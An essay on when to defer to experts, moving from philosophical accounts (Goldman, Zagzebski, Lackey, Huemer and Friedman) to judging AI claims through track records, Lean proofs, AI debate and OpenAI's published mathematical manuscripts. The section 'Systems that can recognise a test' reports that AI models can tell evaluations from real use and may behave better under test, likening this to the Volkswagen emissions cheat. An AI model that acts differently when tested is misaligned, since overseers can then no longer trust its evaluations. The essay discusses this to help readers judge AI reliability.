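A novice who listens to experts argue usually can't tell whether their premises are true or how well those premises support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she watch how the debate goes instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He admits that speed and polish are poor signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Even counting answers is risky, because a novice who can't follow the subject can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and an honest expert may concede a point that a bluffer would dispute.

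She can also ask what other experts think. As with any group of sources, their agreement means little if they all got their opinion from the same place, like the followers of a guru. Goldman works out exactly when a second expert's agreement adds something:

P(second agrees | first says yes and is right) > P(second agrees | first says yes and is wrong)

A second expert's agreement can support a claim even if he doesn't work in isolation from the first, provided he would catch some of the first one's errors. Suppose the first expert's endorsement has raised a hearer's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%. If the second expert repeats 80% of whatever the first says, right or wrong, his agreement leaves her at 90%. If he has instead studied the first expert's reasoning, and would agree with 95% of the correct answers and only 50% of the mistakes, his agreement multiplies her odds by 1.9, which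 takes her to about 94%. But an outsider seldom knows how critically experts read one another. Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on the opinions of their leaders.

Degrees, licences and professional ratings let a novice assess an expert without polling other experts herself. But Goldman points out that these are another form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. A degree in astrology, for example, shows that other astrologers approve of its holder. Even in a respectable profession, people can have better credentials than their ability warrants, and Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's severe criticism of mental health professionals.

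Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group were good value, at least 90% of the company studies of poor-value drugs avoided an unfavourable conclusion. A company study was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely to avoid one when the drug was good value as when it was not. For the nonprofit studies, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 4. The companies may have chosen to study better drugs, in which case their studies deserve more credit than this. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to discover, because the colleagues a novice might ask have it too. Goldman's examples are a field that exaggerates its findings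 to win funding, and one that has excluded people who would have noticed other evidence.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding whom to trust. He argues that a novice can check it even if she couldn't have worked out the answers herself, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2001, few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose his engine can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something the novice doesn't. The novice can then reasonably give some trust to the people that expert has trained or recommends.

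Track records can mislead too. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, at least one will probably get all ten right. Goldman replies that many expert questions, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, have far too many possible answers for luck to explain success. But the patient might have recovered anyway, so the novice needs to compare treated patients with untreated ones. Often she can't get the record at all. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. And on some questions the answer never becomes easy to see. Sarah McGrath has argued, for example, that nobody can independently check who is good at moral judgement.

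In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues against deference more generally. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. This can't be true of all experts, since astronomers can predict eclipses. But it is a good reason to ask for a track record in each field rather than assume that ten years of training has taught someone to predict elections.

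### Judging the way one chooses

This evidence doesn't guarantee that the expert she picks will be right about the operation. But she can still reason reliably about experts, which means choosing sources by a policy that would give her true beliefs in most of the cases where she would use it.

Suppose a man asks people with relevant training, a good record and nothing to gain from the answer, and they are right 90% of the time. His sister believes whoever sounds most certain, and those people are right 60% of the time. Over 200 questions, he ends up with 20 false beliefs and she ends up with 80. If their sources' errors are independent, he will be right when she is wrong on about 72 questions, and she will be right when he is wrong on about 12. After one of those 12, she may tell him that he should have listened to her source, but her luck doesn't make her policy a good one or give him a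 reason to change his.

To find out how reliable a policy for deferring to experts is, a layperson needs cases in which the truth came out later. They then have to assume that the policy works about as well on questions whose answers they never learn. This assumption is a weakness, because experts may take more care over predictions that others will check. Testing the policy this way is still better than judging it by whether they like the conclusions it leads to.

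The same choice can also follow several policies at once. A man who takes his dentist's advice on vitamins is trusting a health professional, which sounds sensible, but he is also trusting a dentist about nutrition, which sounds less sensible. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they haven't agreed on a solution. In practice, he can ask which features of the dentist persuaded him and how often people with those features are right about vitamins.

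A person who cannot check a claim has to decide how he will choose which expert to defer to before he hears their answers. Controversial questions nearly always have qualified people on each side. If he consults experts until one agrees with him, he will find one whether he is right or wrong, so that expert's agreement is no evidence either way. He may sincerely believe that he has deferred to an expert when he has only kept his old opinion.

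### Replacing one's own reasons

Once someone has found a good expert, she has to decide what to do with the reasons she already had. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argued for preemption, the view that people should let an authority's judgement replace their own reasons and not weigh it together with them. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) describes Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but she doesn't count either as a reason for or against stopping.

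The main argument for preemption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a novice is right on 70, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions, of which the expert is right on 27 and the novice on 7. If the novice always follows the expert, she gets 90 right. If she weighs the expert's opinion against her own and sides with herself in a third of the disagreements, without knowing which ones to pick, she gets about 83 right. Raz concluded that she can match the expert's record only by letting the expert's judgement replace hers every time.

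Zagzebski adds that rats are better than people at predicting the next flash of a light that is green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to say green about 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

These examples show that the novice should always give the expert's answer if she has nothing else to go on, but not that she should ignore her own opinion. When she and the expert agree, the answer is right in 63 of 66 cases, or 95%. When they disagree, the expert is right in 27 of 34 cases, or 79%. If she replaces her own reasons entirely with the expert's answer, she will be 90% sure in both cases. If she needs to be 85% sure before taking a risk, she will then wrongly take it when they disagree.

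Raz explicitly assumed that the novice has no other relevant information, but novices often have some. Lackey imagines a woman who regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and who hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. Preemption implies that his word should replace everything she knows about men and women, and that it would then be rational for her to believe him. Lackey instead sees an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to consider along with the rest. For example, a patient who knows she is allergic to penicillin should still take that into account when a doctor prescribes it.

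*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has other bad results. For example, a student might work through a proof and then hear that her professor accepts the theorem. Preemption would have her believe the theorem because of the professor instead of the proof, which seems strange when she understands the mathematics.

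The case for preemption is strongest when a person's own judgement is unreliable. Lackey describes someone who is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is very good at it. If he treats her opinion as one consideration among many, he will use his poor judgement to weigh it, and sexism may affect that decision too. Paulina Sliwa similarly argues that moral advice is useful because it lets people stop deliberating before they rationalise their way out of following it. Someone who weighed all his evidence perfectly, including the evidence of his own bias, would give his own opinion almost no weight. But a biased person can't count on doing that, so a rule of simply believing his colleague may serve him better.

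The right rule for deferring to an expert can vary by subject. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

Preemption also makes it more important to choose the right authority. According to Zagzebski, people may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that beliefs they take from that person will survive their own reflection better than beliefs they work out themselves. Lackey objects that members of a cult or a white supremacist group could easily pass this test, because the group has shaped the beliefs they reflect with. The test becomes easier to pass as the group becomes more isolated.

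In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) answers similar criticism by arguing that surviving conscientious reflection is the only test anyone has. Her critics imagine a father who can't bear to believe that his son has died in a war. He could make his beliefs consistent by rejecting all the evidence of the death. Zagzebski accepts that he could resolve the conflict in more than one way, but says he must look for the most conscientious one. She is right that nobody can check her own mind from the outside, but people can reflect on more than whether their beliefs fit together. A cult member can ask how often her leader's predictions came true. If she finds that they usually failed, she has a reason to doubt him that doesn't depend on the cult's teaching. If the cult prevents her from finding out, her policy of trusting him is unreliable even though she has been conscientious.

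### Should people think for themselves?

The philosopher Michael Huemer recommends deferring to experts on most controversial questions. He argues that people who have spent years studying gun control should be more reliable about it than an ordinary person, because they tend to be more intelligent and know far more about the subject. He also thinks that on most such issues it is much easier to tell who the experts are than what is true.

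The economist David Friedman took the opposite side in a reply to Huemer. He thinks readers can find intelligent people on each side, reject those who argue dishonestly or incoherently, and judge by the remaining arguments, without repeating the experts' research. Readers can spot many faults without technical training. Suppose someone argues that the death penalty doesn't deter murder because American states that have it have more murders. If he never considers that states with more murders may be more likely to adopt the death penalty, a reader can tell that he is dishonest or careless.

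Friedman's best point is that an expert's knowledge rarely covers the whole question. He accepts that climatologists can predict temperatures better than he can. But the effects of a warmer climate on crops and human welfare, and the cost of preventing it, depend on agriculture and economics, about which a climatologist may know little. Huemer agrees, and says he meant that people should defer to climate scientists about whether the planet is warming and why. So someone who wants to defer should first split the question into parts, since different people may be experts on each part, and there may be no experts on a part that depends on moral values.

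Friedman and Huemer disagree more about bias. Friedman thinks that academics can suffer socially or professionally for reaching an unwelcome conclusion on a political subject, and that virologists have an obvious reason to hope that COVID didn't come from a laboratory. He adds that if everyone took Huemer's advice, partisans would have more reason to control who counts as an expert, by deciding who gets funded, promoted and published. Deferring to experts would therefore make them less reliable. A commenter on his essay gives examples of expert error, including the doctors who drove Ignaz Semmelweis out of the profession after he showed that washing hands prevented deaths in childbirth.

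These are good reasons to distrust some experts, but they don't show that an amateur would do better. Amateurs have political loyalties too, and they usually find it easier to spot dishonesty in their opponents than in their allies. Huemer also notes that Friedman relies on other people's expertise more than he admits. When Friedman criticises the economist Paul Krugman for changing his mind about minimum wages, he doesn't give the economic argument. He says that Krugman used to agree with most economists and suggests why Krugman might now be biased.

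By the end of the exchange, both agree that Friedman should think such issues through for himself. Huemer's worry is that very few people are like Friedman and that most will get it wrong. Their agreement helps only readers who know whether they are like Friedman. Suppose that the experts on some subject are right 80% of the time. Of a hundred readers who assess the arguments themselves, ten would be right 85% of the time and the other ninety 60% of the time. If forty readers, including the real ten, believe they are among the ten, they will average about 66% by thinking for themselves. As a group they would do better to defer, although the real ten would do worse. A reader who thinks he is one of the ten should therefore write down his conclusions on questions that events will settle, and compare his record with the experts'.

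### Choosing neither expert

Huemer and Friedman both accept that sometimes a person should conclude that she doesn't have enough evidence to decide. If two surgeons seem equally likely to be right, their opposing answers cancel out, like those of Pollock's two friends who disagreed about the rain. A patient can also lack enough evidence if she learns that the only surgeon she had believed has a financial interest in the operation, since that undercuts his testimony.

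*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can do much better than this when experts conflict. Novices can't assess the issue directly because they lack the experts' training. Goldman proposes that they assess the experts instead, but the paper denies that this will reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified belief. The objection is strongest when a few equally credentialed people disagree and none of them has a public record. It is much weaker when almost every independent specialist is on one side, or when only one of the two experts stands to profit.

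A woman who suspends judgement about which surgeon is right still has to decide whether to have the operation, and she can ask which mistake would be easier to correct. If she can safely wait three months and have the operation then, waiting is sensible.

### Why copying an expert can fail

Experts often give probabilities rather than a yes or no. The simplest rule for deferring to them is to adopt the same probabilities, so if a forecaster gives rain a 75% chance, one does too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that it fails for experts who are not completely certain that they are the ones worth listening to.

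Suppose a man decides to adopt all the opinions of the best geologist in the country, whoever that is. The best geologist is Dr Jones, but she is only 80% sure of that and thinks it might be Dr Lee. Once the man learns that Dr Jones is the best, he should be 100% sure of it, but if he copied all her opinions, he would be only 80% sure. He can't do both, so a rule of copying all of an expert's opinions would prevent him from deferring to any expert who has even a little doubt that she is the best.

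One proposed repair is to adopt the opinions Dr Jones would have if she learned that she was the best geologist. This avoids the contradiction but is too permissive. A forecaster might give rain a 20% chance whenever it is going to rain and an 80% chance whenever it is going to stay dry, without knowing which state of mind she is in. If someone told her which one it was, she could work out the weather with certainty. Under the repaired rule, only what she would think after being told matters, so she counts as someone to defer to, even though anyone who let her place their bets would lose every time.

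Dorst and colleagues propose a condition that lies between these two rules, which they call total trust. Someone totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity X and any threshold t,

own estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

own estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at most t, is at most t

An estimate here is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question such as whether it will rain, the value is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimate is the probability of rain. If a woman learns that the forecaster's probability is at least 70%, her own probability should be at least 70% too.

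This leaves room for self-doubt. Suppose a different forecaster gives rain 90% when it is going to rain and dry weather 80% when it is going to stay dry, again without being sure which of these opinions she holds. A woman who starts at 50% and learns that the forecaster is at 90% should become certain of rain rather than copy the 90%, because the forecaster is at 90% only when it is going to rain. She still totally trusts the forecaster, who is always closer to the truth than her own 50%.

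Dorst and colleagues prove that a person who holds any one of three attitudes to an expert on every subject is committed to the other two. The first is total trust. The second is that, before learning what the expert thinks, she would always be at least as willing to let the expert's probabilities guide her choice as her own. The third is that she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy, where a reasonable measure is one on which people expect to do best by giving their real estimate.

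The theorem describes what deferring involves, but it doesn't identify who deserves it. All three conditions depend on what the person deferring expects, and the cult member can expect her leader to be more accurate than she is about everything. She still needs Goldman's evidence to find out whether that expectation is right.

### A forecaster who is slightly overconfident

Real experts are worth deferring to only on some subjects. On a limited subject, total trust can differ from copying even when the expert has no doubts about herself. *Local Trust*, a post that explains part of this research, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. She gives a probability of 100% on 1/15 of days, 75% on 1/3, 25% on 2/5 and 0% on 1/5. The table shows what someone who knows her well would expect over 300 days.

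| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Rainy days | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so someone who hasn't heard the forecast should give rain 40%. When Alice says 75%, he should believe 70%, because she is a little overconfident on those days. He therefore doesn't copy her forecast, but he does totally trust her about rain. If he learns only that her probability is at least 75%, she has said either 75% or 100%. She does so on 120 days, and it rains on 90 of them, which is exactly 75%. If he learns only that her probability is at most 25%, it rains on 30 of 180 days, or about 17%. In both cases his probability stays within the bound he learned, and the same is true for the other thresholds.

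Suppose that every day he can bet on rain, winning £10 if it rains and losing £10 if it doesn't. If he put the chance of rain at 40% every day, he would never bet and would make nothing. If he uses Alice's probabilities instead, he bets on the 120 days when she says 75% or more, wins 90 times, loses 30 times and makes £600.

Now suppose he would lose £27 on a dry day, so betting makes sense only when the chance of rain is above about 73%. Alice's overconfidence now matters, because she would bet on the days when she says 75% and the true figure is 70%. He loses £110 on those days, but he earns £200 on the 20 days when she says 100%, so he is still £90 better off than if he never bet. If he can hear her forecast before choosing, he can treat her 75% as 70%, bet only when she says 100%, and keep the whole £200.

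| Who decides | £10 lost on a dry day | £27 lost on a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| He does, always believing 40% | £0 | £0 |
| Alice's probabilities | £600 | £90 |
| He does, after correcting her forecast | £600 | £200 |

There is a limit to how overconfident she can be. If it rained on only 50 of the 100 days when she says 75%, then it would rain on 70 of the 120 days when she says at least 75%, about 58% of them. He would no longer totally trust her, and he would lose money on some bets by letting her decide.

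The example also bears on the dispute about preemption. He can think Alice predicts rain better than he does, and prefer her judgement to his own for any bet on it, while still knowing something useful that she doesn't, which is how far to trust her 75%. *Local Trust* describes a similar case, in which a doctor gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. The patient may prefer the doctor's probability to the one she had before the appointment, and do better still by combining it with what she knows of her own medical history. Replacing her own reasons altogether with the doctor's opinion would be equally good only if that opinion already took account of everything relevant that she knows, including how well calibrated the doctor is.

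### Using an expert's probabilities for one's own aims

The man can leave his bets to Alice only if she shares his aims. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney, but in their theorem the choices are based on the expert's probabilities and the deferring person's aims. If Alice earned a commission on every bet, she might bet £10 on each of the 300 days, and he would lose £600 even though her forecasts were as good as before.

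A bettor can protect himself by asking an expert for her probability and placing the bets himself. A patient can do the same with a surgeon who says an operation has a 70% chance of ending her knee pain. The surgeon knows far more about knees, but he may care more than she does about running again, or less about six weeks on crutches. She can accept his 70% and still decline the operation. But if he is paid for each operation, he has a reason to say 70% when he thinks 50%, and she should ask someone who won't be operating.

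## How can an AI claim be judged when its content cannot be checked?

A patient can ask a surgeon where he trained and who pays him. If the figure of 70% comes from an AI system instead, she can't ask it those questions, and she is no better able to check the figure. She has to decide whether to treat the system as she would an expert.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as "epistemic authorities", meaning sources that are much better placed than their users to know about a subject and can help them learn about it. Some philosophers think that an authority must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably exclude machines. Lange draws on the work of Rico Hauswald, who requires only that an authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange thinks the accounts that require beliefs are probably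 wrong, because some AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. This won't persuade anyone who holds such an account, but the patient needn't settle the matter, because whether the AI counts as an authority doesn't change how likely its advice is to be right.

Often nobody can follow how an AI system reached its answer. Lange, citing the philosopher Amber Ross, points out that laypeople can't follow human experts either. A patient may not be able to follow her surgeon's reasoning, but another surgeon could reconstruct it and object to it. Lange acknowledges that many AI systems don't allow this.

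He therefore rejects preemption for AI systems. He worries that people who know a system's excellent record will assume it has considered whatever they know. He thinks a user should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back if the question lies outside the subjects on which people have validated the system, if it shows signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she knows something the system probably didn't take into account.

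The hospital that compared a program with its radiologist can use this rule. The program misreads 30 X-rays in 1,000 and the radiologist misreads 60. If each reading is a yes or no and their errors are independent, they disagree about 86 X-rays, and the program is right about 58 of those. The program is still more likely to be right when they disagree, but its chance of being right falls from 97% to 67%. The hospital could send those 86 X-rays to a third reader and accept the shared readings of the other 914, since only about two of those readings are wrong.

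### What is left of the novice's evidence

The rule works only if somebody has found out how reliable the system is. Most of the evidence that Goldman's novice uses to judge human experts is weaker when the expert is an AI system.

Watching an argument is the least helpful way to judge an AI's claim. Goldman suggested noticing which expert leaves objections unanswered, but a chatbot can produce a reply to any objection. Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, so users don't get the signs that would show a human expert was struggling. A system that declines to answer when it is unsure does give one such sign. Agreement between chatbots is weak evidence if they learned from the same text. Human experts' agreement with an AI's answer is still as good evidence as it ever was, provided they can follow the answer.

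Exams are also less informative about AI programs than about people. A medical exam can cover only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who pass have nearly always learned much more than it tested. We can't assume the same of a program that passes.

An AI system has no career to protect, but the company behind it has interests. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it goes public. That is a good reason to be careful with the company's announcements about what its models have discovered, but a much weaker reason to doubt what ChatGPT tells someone about her knee.

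That leaves the track record.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a user picks 60 of a system's answers at random, checks them, and finds no mistakes. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or less than one in twenty. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 5%. This means that the method would seldom clear a system whose error rate was 5% or more. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this system's error rate is below 5%, which also depends on what she had reason to expect before she started.

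Dividing 3 by the number of checks that found no mistakes gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the error rate. For example, 300 clean checks support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. A single mistake in 60 checks raises the limit from about 5% to about 7.7%.

These limits hold only for questions like the ones she sampled, and only if she chose them at random. She will probably find more errors than average if she checks the answers that look suspicious, and fewer if she checks those that are quickest to look up.

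### Questions that nobody can mark

She can't sample the answers she most needs to trust, and there is good reason to think a system will do worse on those. When a question has a known answer, somebody has usually written it down, and the system may have learned it from that text. It can't have learned the answer to an open question that way.

Training widens the gap in reliability between AI claims that can be checked and those that can't. Developers can mark arithmetic and computer code automatically and reward a model only for getting them right. On other subjects they need a judge, and Marchal and colleagues describe how developers now give that job to a language model with a list of criteria. If the judge can't tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive, training rewards both equally. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presents its model's attempts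 at ten research-level problems, notes a similar difficulty. It is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review, unlike answers to competition questions.

One remedy is to pay experts to check a few of the hard answers. If they check ten and find no errors, that supports an error rate below about 26%. This limit is much looser than the 1% from 300 easy answers, but it applies to the hard questions, which are the ones at issue.

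She can also wait to see whether a claim proves true, as Goldman's novice could with the eclipse. For example, she could ask a system which of 60 drug trials will succeed and compare its answers with the results two years later. But by then the developer will probably have replaced the system, whereas a human forecaster with a good record will still be available.

### Systems that can recognise a test

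In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the emissions correctly, but their results didn't apply to cars on the road.

An AI system might also behave differently in tests, even if nobody designed it to. Test questions tend to be neater than real ones, with a single right answer and no earlier conversation. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of both tests and ordinary use, and found that the best models could tell them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

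A system that can recognise a test may not answer more accurately in one, but if it does, a clean test record loses its value as evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Suppose one system is wrong 1% of the time everywhere, while another is wrong 1% of the time in tests and 10% of the time elsewhere. Each has a 55% chance of answering 60 test questions without a mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a clean result doesn't help distinguish the two systems.

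Testers can avoid this problem by checking answers the system has already given to real users, since nobody had marked those questions as a test. But training might still have made the system careful on the kinds of questions people can check and careless on the rest, and no sample of checkable answers would reveal that.

### Checking part of an answer

People often want to check one long answer rather than a whole system. Suppose an AI system writes a report of 40 statements, each 98% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is

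0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

so it is more likely than not to contain a mistake, even though a reader can be 98% sure of any statement she points to. Errors often come in clusters, for example because several statements depend on the same bad source. If all 40 were certain to stand or fall together, the chance that the whole report is correct would be 98%. Real reports lie somewhere in between.

Spot checks are good at identifying a careless report. Suppose half of reports are careful, with each statement 98% likely to be true, and half are careless, with each statement 80% likely to be true. If a reader checks ten statements at random and finds them all true, her confidence that the report is careful should rise from 50% to 88%. But they are poor at finding a single mistake. If exactly one of a report's 40 statements is false, checking ten at random will miss it three times out of four.

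She can do better by identifying which statements the conclusion depends on. A report that recommends a drug may also mention when the manufacturer opened its first factory, but an error in that date doesn't affect the recommendation. If the recommendation depends on five statements, the chance that all five are true is about 90%, and she can check those five. If one is false, she has one less reason to take the drug, but the drug may still work.

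The five statements may have sources she can read. If a good source clearly supports a statement, she can believe it on the source's authority without having to trust the system. But she still relies on the system not to leave out important evidence, since it might have cited the only favourable trial out of twenty. Karnatak and colleagues therefore want users to be able to read the cited passage, see why the system selected that source, and challenge its answer.

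Someone else can also repeat the work. If a second laboratory gets the same result with its own samples, that is strong evidence for the claim, because the second laboratory is unlikely to have made the same mistake. Running the same program on the same data again shows only that the program is consistent.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes accept a proof without trusting its author, whether that is a person or an AI system. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

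A reader should check that the author hasn't left gaps in the proof, which are marked "sorry" in Lean, or added an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Software can search for both, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and by mistake defines a prime as any odd number. The theorem is then easy, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and the file's name might still suggest that it proves Goldbach's conjecture. A person has to read the definitions to catch the mistake, but this usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

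A Lean proof can also be correct when the written proof beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The bad proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0, although the expression equals 1 there. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which proves the theorem but does not validate the argument they submitted.

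On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. It published a paper together with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. At one point the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves only a weaker bound that uses five. They explicitly make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

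The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work has to check it herself. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical writing in general, because the writing is often ambiguous. A specialist can still compare one statement with its translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a new proof checker meant to make such comparisons easier. The checker records where a formal proof uses each definition, so that a reader can compare the proof with a detailed written one.

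People can also agree that a formal statement has been proved but disagree about what it amounts to. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, then noted that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. The post still rejects the claim that the material solves half of the prize problem. This is only one critic's opinion, but Lean can't settle this kind of dispute.

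Lean also cannot show that a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, each with a formal proof. The mathematician Fournier-Facio complained to Scientific American that the press release for one of them left out two recent papers that had already made progress on the problem, but he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper.

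### Letting two systems argue

Most questions can't be stated in a proof checker such as Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than they do. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. A debater with a false conclusion has to rely on a false step somewhere. The opponent can point to that step, so the judge only has to assess one small claim instead of the whole argument.

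Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried more kinds of questions and found that debate helped when the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. When the judge already had all the information, as with mathematics problems, debate was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone.

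Those results suggest that debate helps most when a judge can verify what the debaters point to, which is easier with a quotation than with a step in an argument about physics. Seeing both sides helped people only slightly in Palod and colleagues' study. Debaters might also produce a long argument whose flaw neither of them can find. And researchers have to score these experiments on questions with known answers, so applying the results to unanswered questions means assuming that they carry over, as with any other track record.

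### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claims of progress on 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might have flaws.

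People who know no advanced mathematics can believe that a formally proved statement follows from the axioms, once someone independent has run the check and looked for gaps and added axioms. They can be surer of this than of most things mathematicians tell them. But they should suspend judgement about whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript until a specialist has compared the two. They should also suspend judgement about whether the result is new and whether the written argument works.

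For the other manuscripts, he has only the company's word that an unreleased model has produced a proof. He can't assume they are as reliable as the Lean-checked results, because nobody picked those at random. People and programs can turn a correct proof into Lean code more easily than a flawed one, so the flawed proofs will tend to be among the manuscripts without Lean code.

The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose it correctly solved 360 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,640. Then 73 of its 433 convincing proofs, or 17%, would be wrong, even though it rarely produced a convincing proof when it failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish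 the problems the model couldn't solve. A reader can trust a Lean proof without seeing them, but they would help the reader judge results that have no Lean proof.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Reports conflict about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

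Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate, since specialists had not had time to read most of the manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant, only one of them formally verified. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. That is mildly reassuring, but would be much more so if many people had been checking. A panel could draw 60 of the unformalised results at random and referee them properly. If all 60 were sound, the error rate for the rest would probably be below 5%.

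Even reports that experts have approved an AI's results need checking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described OpenAI's results as "confirmed" by an advisory group of mathematicians. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had consulted the group about the release and that the group had not endorsed the findings.

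Many mathematicians declined to accept manuscripts but did not say the theorems in them were false. *Information Age* quotes one who found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". He was refusing to work through an unreadable proof, and the theorem could still be true. The article's writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Unless ChatGPT identified a mistake that a mathematician can confirm, its denial is weak evidence, because a reader who doesn't trust one model's proof has no better reason to trust another model's rejection of it.

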